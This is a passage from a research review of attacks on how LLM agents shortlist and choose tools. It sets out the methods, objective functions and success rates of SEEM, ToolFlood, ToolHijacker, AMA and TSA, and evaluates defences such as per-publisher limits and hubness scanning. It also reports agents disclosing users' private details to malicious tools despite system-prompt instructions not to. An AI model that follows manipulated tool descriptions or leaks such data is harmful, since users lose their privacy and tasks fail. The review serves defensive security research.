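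The researchers may not have known about all of each other's work. The ToolCommander, SEEM and ToolHijacker papers don't cite Nestaas and colleagues, and SEEM doesn't cite ToolCommander. Differences in terminology probably made related work harder to find. Ye and colleagues wrote about the "execution stage", Nestaas and colleagues about plugins and search engine optimisation, and the ToolCommander team about "tool scheduling".

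### Why there was so little work

Nobody seems to have asked security researchers why they studied tool outputs first. Papers from the period describe the conditions they worked in, but any link between those conditions and the neglect of tool selection is an inference.

Many early agents had few tools to choose from, or no choice at all. *What Are Tools Anyway?*, a March 2024 survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues, describes some systems whose developers assigned the tools in advance, so the model didn't need to select any, and others in which the model chose among five to ten. An outsider had no obvious way to add a tool to an agent like Bing Chat, but could put text on a web page that the agent would read. This is probably the best explanation because it also accounts for the early interest in outputs.

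The late growth of tool registries explains the surge of research in 2025 better than it explains the lack of research in 2023. *MCPTox* reports tens of thousands of MCP servers less than a year after the protocol's launch in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, mentions only "hundreds" in early 2026, so the number evidently depends on what one counts. But open marketplaces existed before MCP. ToolBench took its tools from one called RapidAPI, and OpenAI had already opened and replaced a plugin store by the time Nestaas and colleagues published their attack.

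Researchers were also used to treating tool selection as a matter of accuracy. Five of the nine tool-use benchmarks in the 2024 survey did not run the tools at all, because hosting them was expensive and their outputs could change or fail. Several of these instead checked whether the model named the right tool. None of the entries in such a test are malicious, so a wrong choice counts as the model's mistake. Wang and colleagues discuss safe usage only briefly, among the properties that benchmarks did not yet measure. This habit may have delayed security research, although this is an inference. The material for security tests was available, and Shi and colleagues later made one by adding malicious entries to MetaTool, a 2023 accuracy benchmark.

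According to the same survey, selection accuracy can measure planning ability, and Zhang and colleagues also classify selection as planning. This classification makes research on selection harder to find, so the neglect may look somewhat worse than it was, but it can't explain why InjecAgent and AgentDojo have no dishonest entries.

Finally, successful attacks on selection may go unnoticed. If an agent picks the attacker's weather tool and the forecast is right, the user has no reason to complain. Nestaas and colleagues note that users often can't see why a model chose a plugin, and SEEM changes a tool's text without affecting how the tool works. A benchmark that only checks whether the task was completed would also record a success. The main victim may be a rival developer who loses business. This explanation is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced what researchers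 studied.

### Has the gap closed?

The gap in attention has largely closed for attacks. In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs described how instructions hidden in MCP tool descriptions could hijack an agent, and named this "tool poisoning". SEEM and ToolHijacker followed in April and MCPTox in August. Zhang and colleagues' test suite, also from 2025, includes lookalike tool names and descriptions written to make the model prefer a tool. Wibowo and Polyzos, whose survey covers work from 2023 to 2026, list threats to selection separately from threats to invocation. Besides ToolHijacker, they cite ToolTweak, which rewrites tool descriptions to make them more appealing.

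Four entries in MCP-38, from March 2026, directly concern tool choice: hidden instructions in descriptions, imitation of a tool's name, the same imitation across different servers, and wording that biases the model's preference. Shen and colleagues included a threat only if there was evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in real use. They found that four established security frameworks had no precise terms for attacks on a choice that depends on natural language. In MITRE ATT&CK, one of the four, a poisoned description would have to be classified as a supply chain compromise.

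There is less evidence from real use. Shen and colleagues mention user reports of poisoned descriptions in two registries, Smithery and Glama, but neither of the two incidents they describe in most detail was an attack on selection. In one, malicious files in public GitHub repositories caused a coding assistant to leak private data, which is an attack through tool outputs. The other was a flaw in a software package that let malicious servers run commands on users' machines.

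Not every recent survey treats selection as a separate problem. Chu divides agent security into seven layers, none of which is for selection. The tool layer covers trust in what tools return, and an "ecosystem" layer covers poisoned MCP tools and compromised software packages. The survey also shows that the wider subject grew quickly. When Chu extended the search from April 2025 to April 2026, the number of papers on immediate attacks in the ecosystem layer rose from four to eight.

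Benchmarks still cover tool selection only partly. MCPTox tests poisoned tool descriptions with 1,348 cases based on 45 real servers, but it doesn't measure whether an attacker can get the agent to choose the attacker's tool. If the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, MCPTox counts the attack as a failure, because the aim is to misuse a legitimate tool without drawing attention. It also puts every tool entry directly in the system prompt, so there is no retriever to attack. Zhang and colleagues' suite does test the choice of tool. Researchers have mostly built their own tests for attacks on retrieval and choice together. ToolCommander, SEEM and ToolHijacker all used ToolBench, but with different queries, target tools and measures of success, so their results aren't directly comparable.

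Defences are the least developed area. Chu's survey covers agent security as a whole, and its search ended in April 2026. Of its 116 papers, 64 are about attacks on models, tools, groups of agents or the ecosystem, 18 are about defences and 13 are about benchmarks and evaluation. Wibowo and Polyzos name specific attacks on selection, but the protections they recommend are for tool use in general, such as validating inputs and restricting permissions. Shen and colleagues are more specific and recommend checking that tool names are unique, removing commands from descriptions and filtering out text that could bias the choice. For the ecosystem layer, Chu lists code signing and checks on where a tool came from. These can confirm who published an entry and whether anyone has altered it since, but a signed description can still be misleading.

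## How can an attacker manipulate the retriever that shortlists tools?

A retriever compares the user's request with text that each tool's developer wrote, so a developer can raise a tool's ranking just by editing that text. Honest developers do this too, and Anthropic advises them to add common keywords to a tool's description so that Anthropic's tool search can find the tool more easily.

An attacker can manipulate the retriever to get a malicious tool onto the shortlist. With enough entries, the attacker can also push every legitimate tool off it, leaving the selector with only malicious tools to choose from.

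### Rewording one tool's description

SEEM, the black-box attack from April 2025, rewords the entry of an existing tool. One motive is money, because many tools charge for use and several often do the same job. *Select Me! When You Need a Tool* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the SEEM paper, lists four competing job-search services from the marketplace RapidAPI.

The attacker collects a sample of requests $Q$ and looks for the altered text $\tilde t$ that solves

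$$\max_{\tilde t}\; \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} G(q, \tilde t)$$

When the target is a retriever, $G$ is higher the better the tool ranks for request $q$. When the target is a language model, $G$ is 1 if the model picks the tool and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker can't calculate the best text directly, so SEEM searches for it by trial and error:

1. It gives each word in the description an importance score, to find the words that are most worth changing.
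2. It tries replacements for these words, queries the system with each one, and keeps whichever helps most. This is a greedy search, which means that it never goes back on an earlier choice.
3. It then changes individual characters. Here it uses a beam search, which keeps several promising versions at each step instead of only the best one.

The attack ignores the quarter of requests that match the tool worst, because tailoring the text to them would make it match the others less well. About 300 sample requests and 1,000 trial edits were enough. On one retriever, more edits made the results worse because the text overfitted the sample.

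The table shows the percentage of requests for which the target tool ranked first, in the top three, or in the top five against similar tools from ToolBench. The figures are averages over 20 randomly chosen target tools. BM25 matches words, Ada is an older OpenAI encoder, and API-retriever is ToolBench's own retriever.

| Retriever | First place, before and after | Top 3, before and after | Top 5, before and after |
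|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 9.9 → 70.5 | 34.1 → 89.0 | 57.0 → 93.7 |
| Ada | 12.9 → 59.1 | 53.4 → 84.3 | 82.3 → 96.4 |
| API-retriever | 12.4 → 45.5 | 38.6 → 81.4 | 66.3 → 93.0 |

If the selector receives five tools, the last column matters more than the large increase in first-place rankings. Before the attack, these tools were on a five-tool shortlist for 57% to 82% of requests, so the attack had less room to raise that rate.

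SEEM also failed to make a tool rank well for requests unrelated to its function. After the attack, no retriever put the target tool in the top five for even 1% of these requests. Chen and colleagues report that Ada placed it in the top three 650 times as often as before, a rise from 0.0008% to 0.52%.

The altered descriptions are often easy for a person to spot. For BM25, the search filled a map tool's description with everyday words from people's requests, such as "can", "provide" and "need". For Ada, it misspelled most of the description of a tool about the video game Diablo 4 and replaced the game's name with that of another game, Warcraft. The tool then ranked first for 77% of requests, up from 11%.

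A registry could have a language model rewrite every description in plain prose before indexing it. This would probably remove the misspellings, but a model without information about what the tool does would leave "Warcraft" in place.

### Does the altered text work on other systems?

An attacker who can't query the target system could prepare the text on a different retriever. In SEEM's tests, the results depended heavily on which retriever was used. Text prepared on Ada raised the target tool's first-place rate from 9.9% to 47.9% on BM25 and from 12.4% to 33.3% on API-retriever. Text prepared on BM25 lowered the tool's top-five rate on Ada from 82.3% to 48.8%. Text prepared on API-retriever also lowered the tool's ranking on Ada.

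Chen and colleagues attacked language models separately, without a retriever, giving the models seven tools for answering science questions. The attack raised the share of requests for which the model used the target tool from 5.2% to 99.3% for Vicuna 7B and from 34.9% to 95.3% for Llama 3 8B, both small models.

Larger models were harder to influence. GPT-3.5's use of the target tool rose from 37% to 46%, a relative gain of 24%. (The paper's text gives 124%, which is the new rate as a percentage of the old one.) GPT-4o's rose from 22% to 30%. Text prepared on GPT-3.5 also worked on the two small models, but text prepared on either small model slightly lowered GPT-3.5's use of the tool.

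Some of the gain on GPT-3.5 may be luck. Seven altered descriptions of an image-captioning tool produced rates between 30% and 46%, compared with 37% for the original. Replacing the first word with the French "Ce" raised the rate to 44%, while "Cette" lowered it to 34%. An attacker who tries many versions and keeps the best will usually find some improvement. Chen and colleagues also measured the rate on the same requests they had used for the search.

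None of these tests shows whether a selector would choose a tool with a garbled description after the retriever shortlists it. ToolHijacker targets both steps by writing one part of the description for the retriever and another for the selector.

### Newer retrievers and download counts

In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) attacked a more recent OpenAI encoder, text-embedding-3-small. They used agent skills, which are packages of written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them, and took 100 popular ones from ClawHub, a skill registry.

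The attack adds about 20 tokens to the end of a skill's main file, roughly 1% of its length. A small language model generates possible continuations, and a beam search keeps those that bring the file closest to a target query such as "email" or "travel". The altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of cases. It reached the top five 65% of the time when ranked against the top 20 skills in its category.

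When the researchers prepared the text on a different encoder without using its internals, the skill reached the top five only 24% to 27% of the time, close to the 25% expected if it were placed at random among about 20 skills. The transferred text usually raised the skill's score, but not by enough to outrank its competitors.

Popularity signals made the attack harder but didn't stop it. Saha and colleagues simulated a ranking like ClawHub's, which scores skills on matching words and meaning, then adds points for downloads. With an average number of downloads, altered skills beat the baseline in 74% of cases. With no downloads, they beat newly published skills 94% of the time, but only 40% of the time an hour later.

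### How five entries can hide the right tool

The exchange-rate example from the first section shows how an attacker can push a legitimate tool off the shortlist. Suppose the retriever passes on five tools instead of three. One user asks for the current rate between the dollar and the yuan, and the encoder again gives this request the vector (2, 2, 1). Another user asks how many yuan a dollar buys right now. The second request emphasizes live data more, so its vector is (2, 2, 2).

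An attacker publishes five tools, all of which claim to convert currencies at live rates. Their descriptions are near-duplicates with slightly different wording.

| Tool entry | Publisher | Vector | Cosine with first request | Cosine with second request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fx_live` | attacker | (3, 3, 2) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| `rate_now` | attacker | (4, 4, 3) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| `money_rates` | attacker | (5, 4, 3) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
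| `fx_quotes` | attacker | (3, 2, 2) | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| `convert_live` | attacker | (2, 3, 2) | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| `currency_converter` | honest | (2, 2, 0) | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| `exchange_rates` | honest | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Before the attack, `exchange_rates` was on the shortlist for both requests, and a careful selector could pick it. Now the attacker's tools fill all five places on both shortlists. Four would have been enough to push `exchange_rates` off the first user's shortlist, because `currency_converter` already ranked above it, but pushing it off the second user's takes all five.

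An attacker fills a shortlist of k tools when at least k malicious entries are closer to the request than the closest honest one. The attacker doesn't need to know what the honest entries contain, as long as the malicious ones are close enough to what users ask.

### How ToolFlood chooses its entries

In *ToolFlood*, first published in March 2026, Jawad and Brunel turned this idea into an automated attack. They assume that the attacker can publish up to hundreds of tools in an open registry but can't see the retriever, its results or the legitimate entries. The attacker has a collection of likely requests and a shadow model, which here is an encoder the attacker runs privately as a stand-in for the target.

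ToolFlood first generates far more tool entries than it needs. In each of 1,000 rounds, it draws 20 requests at random from a set of 100 on one subject, such as air quality or music. GPT-4o mini then writes ten tool names and descriptions that should suit all 20 requests. Writing for a group of requests produces entries that lie between them in the retriever's embedding space, so each entry can match several.

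The attack then selects the most useful of these 10,000 candidates. An entry covers a request if the cosine of their vectors, according to the shadow model, is at least 0.7. ToolFlood repeatedly picks the entry that covers the most unfinished requests, and a request is finished once five entries cover it. For a set of entries $M$ with at most $B$ members, the goal is

$$\max_{|M| \le B} \; \sum_{q \in Q} \min\{r,\, N(q; M)\}$$

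where $N(q; M)$ is the number of entries in $M$ that cover request $q$, and $r$ is the number of places to fill, in this case five. The minimum ensures that a sixth entry for a finished request earns nothing, so the attacker doesn't waste entries on it.

Generating the candidates cost about 25 US cents, and selecting from them took around ten minutes on an ordinary laptop processor. A much smaller model, Ministral 3B, wrote entries that worked about as well as GPT-4o mini's.

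### How many entries are needed?

Jawad and Brunel tested ToolFlood on ten subjects from ToolBench, with 50 new requests for each and a pool of 11,759 legitimate tools. The attack used an average of 145 entries per subject and took all five places on the shortlist for 91% of requests. The selector chose a malicious tool for 94.6% of requests with GPT-4o, 95.0% with GPT-5 mini and 96.1% with GPT-4o mini.

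The 145 entries make up about 1.2% of the pool but cover only one subject. Covering all ten subjects at the same rate would take about 1,450 entries. Publishing 200 ordinary entries without aiming them at particular requests had almost no effect, and the selector chose one of them at most 1% of the time.

The results are less consistent with fewer entries. With 30 entries per subject, the attack filled 84% of shortlists in one test but averaged 41% in a breakdown by subject, ranging from 16% for finance to 72% for air quality. The selector still chose a malicious tool for 79% of requests on average in that breakdown. An attacker who doesn't need to hide every legitimate tool can therefore use far fewer than 145 entries.

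ToolFlood transfers between encoders better than SEEM's garbled text does. Its descriptions are ordinary sentences about the subject, which most encoders place near the matching requests. With a small open encoder (22 million parameters) as the shadow model and 30 entries per subject, attacks on three other retrievers filled between 73% and 87% of shortlists. One of those retrievers was trained specifically to find tools.

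The attacker also has to guess the length of the shortlist. Entries prepared for a five-tool shortlist filled 82% of five-tool shortlists but only 52% of ten-tool ones. Preparing for ten tools took 311 entries, which filled 82% of ten-tool shortlists.

So many new entries may go unnoticed in a large open registry. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026, a net increase of about 195 a day since mid-July. One server in a random sample offered 300 tools, so an attacker might not need many servers.

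The attack also requires the agent to search a pool that strangers can add to. Anthropic's tool search covers only tools that the application's developer has supplied, up to 10,000. Its two built-in versions match words or text patterns rather than vectors, but developers can substitute an encoder-based search. Jawad and Brunel didn't test ToolFlood against word matching alone.

### Why a better selector doesn't help

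The selector can only choose from the tools the retriever shortlists, so if all five are malicious, it cannot pick a benign one, no matter how well the model understands the request. This explains why GPT-4o did hardly better than GPT-4o mini, and a newer model would face the same limit.

A more careful model could decline to use any of the tools. GPT-4o did this for 7.0% of requests during an attack with 100 entries per subject, up from 2.0% before the attack. Declining protects the user from a malicious tool, but the task still fails because the legitimate tool is hidden.

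An agent that writes its own searches could also search again or ask for more results. Claude can ask Anthropic's search for more than the default five. Malicious tools fill the whole shortlist less often when it is longer, but when Jawad and Brunel tested entries designed to fill five places against a ten-tool shortlist, GPT-4o mini still chose a malicious tool for 80% of requests. After a language model paraphrased the requests, the attack still filled 89.2% of shortlists, compared with 89.4% before.

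Agents often fail to find the right tool even when nobody is attacking them. *Hell or High Water* (2025), a benchmark in which agents search for tools, found that in 53% to 66% of failed tasks, the correct tool never appeared in the search results. *LiveMCPBench* (2025), which tests agents on a large set of MCP tools, also found that most errors came from retrieval and that agents often failed to improve their queries after poor results. Current models may search better, but ToolFlood's tests don't include agents that search repeatedly.

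### Defences against flooding

Jawad and Brunel tested six defences, one at a time, against 100 entries per subject on ToolBench. GPT-4o was the selector, and the shortlist had five places. The results are percentages of requests.

| Defence | Whole shortlist malicious | Malicious tool chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 84.8 |
| Prompt injection filter (Llama Prompt Guard) | 89.4 | 84.8 |
| Word matching combined with vectors | 85.6 | 84.2 |
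| Removal of near-duplicates | 74.6 | 83.6 |
| Reranking for variety | 40.2 | 74.6 |
| Ranking by publisher's reputation | 56.2 | 68.8 |
| At most two tools per publisher | 0.0 | 41.4 |

The injection filter had no effect because ToolFlood's entries contain no instructions. Removing near-duplicates hardly helped because the entries differ enough from one another. The near-duplicate filter only removed a tool if its cosine similarity with a higher-ranked tool was above 0.92.

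A filter like this can remove the wrong tool. In the currency example, `fx_live` ranks first for the first request, and its cosine with `exchange_rates` is also 0.92 (0.924 before rounding). The filter would delete four of the attacker's tools and `exchange_rates`, but keep `fx_live`.

A stricter filter could compare the wording instead. Afsar found no near-duplicate wording between different developers' servers in a sample of 2,756 tools, so such a filter would rarely affect honest tools. But it would miss an attacker who uses a language model to vary the wording.

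Reranking for variety starts with the tool that best matches the request and then favours tools unlike those already picked. This returned some legitimate tools to the shortlist, but the best match was often malicious and kept first place. The reputation test used assumed scores, with a perfect 1 for honest publishers and 0.3 for the attacker. A real registry would need a way to tell them apart, and a new honest developer might score no better than the attacker.

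Another possible defence is to look for entries that turn up in too many searches. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that does this for document collections. Researchers call a vector a hub if it lies close to an unusually large number of others. In an earlier experiment on image search, a single hub that an attacker built from only 100 queries came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

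The scanner runs many sample queries and counts how often each item appears among the top results. According to Habler and colleagues, a normal document appears for 2% to 5% of queries and a malicious hub for 20% to 50% or more. A scan of the whole collection can miss hubs aimed at a single subject, but scanning each subject separately found all of them in the researchers' tests.

ToolFlood would be harder to catch by counting how often each entry appears, because its appearances are spread across many entries. If 145 entries fill all five places for every request on a subject, each appears for about 3.4% of those requests on average, which is within the normal range. Some would appear more often, and entries in a smaller flood of 30 would average about 17%. Counting appearances by publisher would make even the larger flood obvious if one account had published all of it.

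The limit of two tools per publisher depends on the same condition. It prevented complete takeovers because the attacker published everything from one account and could hold only two of the five places. With three accounts, the attacker could fill the list again. Verifying publishers' identities would make extra accounts harder to get, but attackers can also steal accounts. Jawad and Brunel point to a September 2025 incident at npm, a registry of JavaScript software, in which a worm used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under the packages' real names.

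## How can a malicious tool entry win the model's choice?

ToolFlood pushes every legitimate tool off the shortlist. If an attacker publishes only one tool, it usually shares the shortlist with legitimate tools that do what the user wants.

Shi and colleagues designed ToolHijacker for this situation. Its descriptions have a part for the retriever, R, followed by a part for the selector, S.

### Rehearsing on stand-ins

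ToolHijacker's attacker can't inspect or query the target system and doesn't know how many tools it shortlists. The attacker only chooses the kind of request to capture, called the target task. In the exchange-rate example, this might be any request for the current rate between two currencies.

The attacker then builds a private imitation of the whole selection process. It has a shadow retriever, a shadow model in the role of the selector, a set of invented requests for the target task, and invented tool entries, some relevant to the task and some not. Let $q'_1, \dots, q'_m$ be the invented requests, $D'$ the invented tool pool and $E'$ the shadow model. The attacker looks for the entry $d_t$ that solves

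$$\max_{d_t}\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\Big[E'\big(q'_i,\ \operatorname{Top-}k'(q'_i;\ D' \cup \{d_t\})\big) = o_t\Big]$$

where $o_t$ is an output that names the attacker's tool and $k'$ is the attacker's guess at the length of the shortlist. The sum counts the invented requests for which the imitation system ends up choosing the attacker's tool.

An attacker can't calculate the best entry directly, because changing a word either flips the model's choice or has no visible effect. Shi and colleagues therefore write a short, sensible tool name by hand and work on R and S one after the other.

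### The part for the retriever

The simpler way to write R is to show a language model the invented requests and ask it for a general description of a tool that could answer all of them. Encoders place this description close to the matching requests, as they do with ToolFlood's entries, so the attacker needs no access to any retriever.

The second method uses an open retriever whose internal weights the attacker can read. It starts from the text produced by the first method and replaces tokens to increase the average similarity to the invented requests:

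$$\max_{R}\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Sim}\big(f'(q'_i),\, f'(R \oplus S)\big)$$

Here $f'$ is the shadow retriever's encoder. HotFlip, an older technique, chooses the replacements using gradients, which estimate how much changing a particular token would change the score.

### The part for the selector

For S, the version without gradients uses a second language model, the attacker model, to write and revise the text. The search has the shape of a tree, with each sentence branching into new variants:

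1. The search starts from a plain sentence that names the tool and asks for it to be chosen.
2. The attacker model writes two variants of each sentence currently under consideration.
3. The shadow model tests every variant on all five invented requests. For each request, it chooses from a list with the attacker's tool and four others.
4. If a variant wins all five times, the search ends. Otherwise, the search keeps up to ten of the best variants, and the attacker model gets the test results before it writes the next ones.

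Every list in step 3 includes the attacker's tool, so the search for S covers only cases where R has already got the tool shortlisted. In the task that Shi and colleagues studied most closely, the search needed only one round of 12 model queries, two to write the variants and ten to test them.

The gradient version needs an open shadow model. Instead of counting wins, it calculates how probable the desired answer is and changes the tokens of S to make that answer more probable. It minimises a total of three losses, $\mathcal{L}_1 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_2 + \beta \mathcal{L}_3$, where

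$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log E'(o_t \mid x, S), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = -\log E'(\text{name} \mid x, S),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_3 = -\frac{1}{\gamma} \sum_{j=1}^{\gamma} \log E'(T_j \mid x_{\text{before}},\, T_1, \dots, T_{j-1})$$

In these formulas, $x$ is the rest of the prompt, $x_{\text{before}}$ is the part before S, and $T_1, \dots, T_\gamma$ are the tokens of S. A negative logarithm is small when a probability is high, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The first loss covers the full answer, and the second covers only the tool's name within it. The third keeps S readable and is based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Shi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2 and $\beta$ to 0.1. They also moved the attacker's entry around the list during the search so that S would not depend on one position.

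Readability mattered most to the attack's success. The success rate on GPT-4o was 95% with all three losses, 54% without the first, 56% without the second and 5% without the third, the readability loss. Shi and colleagues think the selector treats nonsensical text as a sign that something is wrong.

### Results on eight models

Shi and colleagues tested ToolHijacker on two datasets: MetaTool, which has 199 legitimate tools, and ToolBench, which has 9,650 after they removed duplicates and empty descriptions. For each dataset, they chose ten target tasks and prepared 100 test requests per task, none of which the attacker had used. The attacker added one entry to the pool, and the retriever, OpenAI's Ada encoder, shortlisted five tools.

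The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent. The tree search used Llama 3.3 70B as its shadow model, and the gradient version used Llama 3 8B.

| Selector | MetaTool, tree search | MetaTool, gradients | ToolBench, tree search | ToolBench, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.2 | 99.8 | 91.7 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.0 | 100 | 80.6 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.0 | 97.2 | 82.1 | 89.2 |
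| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 99.4 | 90.8 | 94.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 85.4 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 74.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1 | 92.0 | 93.6 | 85.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.0 | 92.8 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | 96.7 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 83.9 |

When the shadow model and the target are the same, the result doesn't show whether the attack works on an unknown model. But the rates are also high for the Claude and GPT models, which the attacker never queried. Without an attack, the eight models picked a suitable tool for at least 90% of requests.

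An earlier version of the paper, which used seven tasks per dataset, reported 96.43% for the tree search on GPT-4o and MetaTool, almost the same as the later figure.

Older attacks did much worse than ToolHijacker on GPT-4o. Five kinds of handwritten injection succeeded in 1% to 28% of trials, mostly because the retriever rarely shortlisted text so unrelated to the request. JudgeDeceiver, which is not designed to influence retrieval, reached 30.2% on MetaTool and 26.4% on ToolBench. PoisonedRAG was the best of the older methods, with 39.3% on MetaTool and 58.3% on ToolBench. It tailors its text to one request at a time, unlike ToolHijacker, which writes one description to work for several.

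### Getting shortlisted and getting chosen

The overall success rate is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{chosen}) = P(\text{shortlisted}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{shortlisted})$$

On ToolBench, the retriever shortlisted the tree-search entries for 96.1% of requests, and GPT-4o chose them for 88.2% of all requests. When they were shortlisted, GPT-4o chose them about 92% of the time (88.2 / 96.1). The attack failed at the retriever for 3.9% of requests and at the selector for another 7.9%.

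The same calculation for the gradient version gives 83.9 / 97.8, or about 86%. Its entries got onto the shortlist slightly more often, but the model chose them less often once they were there.

All eight models were tested with the same retriever and entries, so the calculation also shows how they differ as selectors. With the tree-search entries on the list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the attacker's tool 97% of the time, more often than the less capable GPT-3.5, which chose it 81% of the time.

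Shi and colleagues also tested R and S separately on one MetaTool task, with GPT-4o as the selector. The last column shows what the calculation above gives for their results.

| Version | Description contains | Shortlisted (%) | Chosen (%) | Chosen once shortlisted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | R and S | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Tree search | R only | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Tree search | S only | 65 | 63 | 97 |
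| Gradients | R and S | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Gradients | R only | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradients | S only | 99 | 16 | 16 |

With R alone, the malicious tool was always on the list but was hardly ever chosen. Five legitimate tools also suited the task, so a relevant description didn't set it apart. With only the S produced by the tree search, the retriever left the malicious tool off the list about a third of the time, but GPT-4o nearly always chose it when it was listed.

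The roles of R and S are less separate in the gradient version. S alone was enough to get the tool shortlisted, because the optimisation had added task-related words to it. The model then chose the tool only 16% of the time, so S seems to depend on the R that the attacker had prepared with it.

A very short shortlist makes the attack somewhat harder. If the retriever passes only one tool to the selector, the malicious entry must rank first to be chosen. The tree-search entry ranked first for 89% of requests. When the shortlist had room for four or more tools, the entry was always on it, and GPT-4o chose it about 99% of the time.

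Guessing the list's length wrongly can hurt the attacker more. Shi and colleagues prepared entries for lists of two tools. As the real list grew from one tool to five, taking in more legitimate tools, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 16% for the tree search and 50% for the gradient version. Publishing a second entry that promoted the same malicious tool brought the rate back to nearly 100%.

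### How good must the stand-ins be?

For the tree search, the choice of shadow model made little difference. Shi and colleagues tried eight shadow models against the same eight targets, again on one task, and the average ASR was always between 94% and 100%. A single invented request was enough for an ASR of at least 92%. The result was also the same for all four retrievers they tested, including one trained on ToolBench.

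The gradient version was more sensitive to the choice of shadow model and the number of invented requests. With Llama 2 7B as the shadow model, its ASR averaged 81% and reached only 34% on Llama 3 70B, while with Llama 3 8B it averaged 97%. The ASR was 32% with one invented request and 98% with seven. This version adjusts individual tokens to suit a particular model, so it's not surprising that its text transfers less reliably than whole sentences written by a language model. SEEM's misspelled descriptions had a similar problem.

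The choice of attacker model, which writes the variants, mattered more than the choice of shadow model, which tests them. Variants written by Llama 2 7B had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 69%, compared with 99% for those written by GPT-4o. Since an attacker can rent a strong model, better models make the attack easier to prepare.

### Attractive entries without a command

ToolHijacker's S is an appeal to the selector, and a person who reads the description may notice it. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, AMA, that omits this appeal. AMA searches for a name, a description and a list of arguments that an agent prefers because the tool sounds like a good match.

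AMA also works by generating and testing. A language model receives sample requests, the entries of normal tools and the malicious entries tried so far, together with how often an agent chose each of them. It then writes a batch of new entries. Each one gets a score

$$V = p_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{parent}})$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the share of sample requests for which the agent chose the new entry, $p_{\text{parent}}$ is the share for the entry it came from, and $\lambda$ sets how much improvement counts. With $\lambda = 1$, an entry that rose from 20% to 50% scores 0.80, while one that rose from 55% to 60% scores 0.65. The search would rank the first entry higher, even though it currently wins less often, because that line of revision is improving faster. The best entries become the parents of the next batch.

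Mo and colleagues tested AMA on agents in ten simulated jobs, such as managing a share portfolio. The attacker knew the agent's field and tools in the targeted tests, but neither in the untargeted tests. Each agent held a made-up user's personal details, with instructions in its system prompt not to disclose them. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool.

The table shows the ASRs in percent. In the "plain request" columns, a language model wrote the malicious entry without AMA's repeated testing.

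| Model | Targeted, plain request | Targeted, AMA | Untargeted, plain request | Untargeted, AMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 95.6 | 73.8 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.4 | 94.8 | 74.0 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.4 | 94.5 | 25.6 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.4 | 81.4 | 6.8 | 23.1 |

The paper's headline range of 81% to 95% covers only the targeted tests. Mo and colleagues' description of the untargeted attack as slightly weaker fits only the first two models. On GPT-4o mini, its success rate was almost three quarters lower than the targeted attack's, so knowing what the agent does evidently helps the attacker a lot.

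AMA's optimisation added only 4 to 12 percentage points to the success rate in targeted trials. Entries that a language model wrote from a plain request already succeeded in 72% to 90% of those trials. Much of the entries' success probably comes from a fluent description that fits the agent's field. Mo and colleagues found that agents were particularly likely to choose tools described with words such as "comprehensive".

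Adding a direct command to use the tool raised the untargeted rate on GPT-4o mini from 23.1% to 97.2%. AMA was designed to avoid such visible instructions, and the difference shows how much influence an attacker gives up by leaving them out.

Once an agent called the malicious tool, it usually supplied the information the tool requested. In the targeted tests on GPT-4o mini, the agent called the tool 81.4% of the time and supplied 81.1% of the details the attacker wanted. Credit card numbers were the only notable exception. The instruction not to disclose anything gave hardly any protection, so the user's privacy depended almost entirely on which tool the agent chose.

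Mo and colleagues repeated the tests with the tools offered through MCP. The targeted attack success rate fell by about ten percentage points on the Gemma and Llama models and six on Qwen2.5, but stayed at 81% on GPT-4o mini. They say MCP gives moderate protection to the more cautious models, including GPT-4o mini, but their results for that model don't support this.

### Near-copies of a legitimate tool

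Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, published in October, start from the description of a particular legitimate tool. Their attack, TSA, rewords it until agents prefer the copy to the original. Formally, the attacker looks for a description $d_t$ that solves

$$\max_{d_t}\; \Pr_{q}\big[M(q,\ \{d_1, \dots, d_{n-1}\} \cup \{d_t\}) = d_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(d_t, d_b) \le \eta$$

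where $M$ is the agent's model, $q$ is a request for the task, $d_b$ is the legitimate tool's description and $\Delta$ measures how far apart the two are in meaning. In practice, TSA doesn't calculate $\Delta$. It measures perplexity instead and tells the model that rewrites the descriptions to keep it low.

TSA starts with ten versions of the legitimate description, eight of which include an appeal to choose the tool. A shadow model then picks a tool for each version, and a small language model rewrites the descriptions based on the outcome. AMA records only how often an entry wins, but TSA distinguishes four outcomes:

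- If the shadow model chose the malicious tool, TSA makes only small changes, mainly to make the text more natural.
- If it chose the legitimate tool several times in a row, TSA rewrites the description more boldly.
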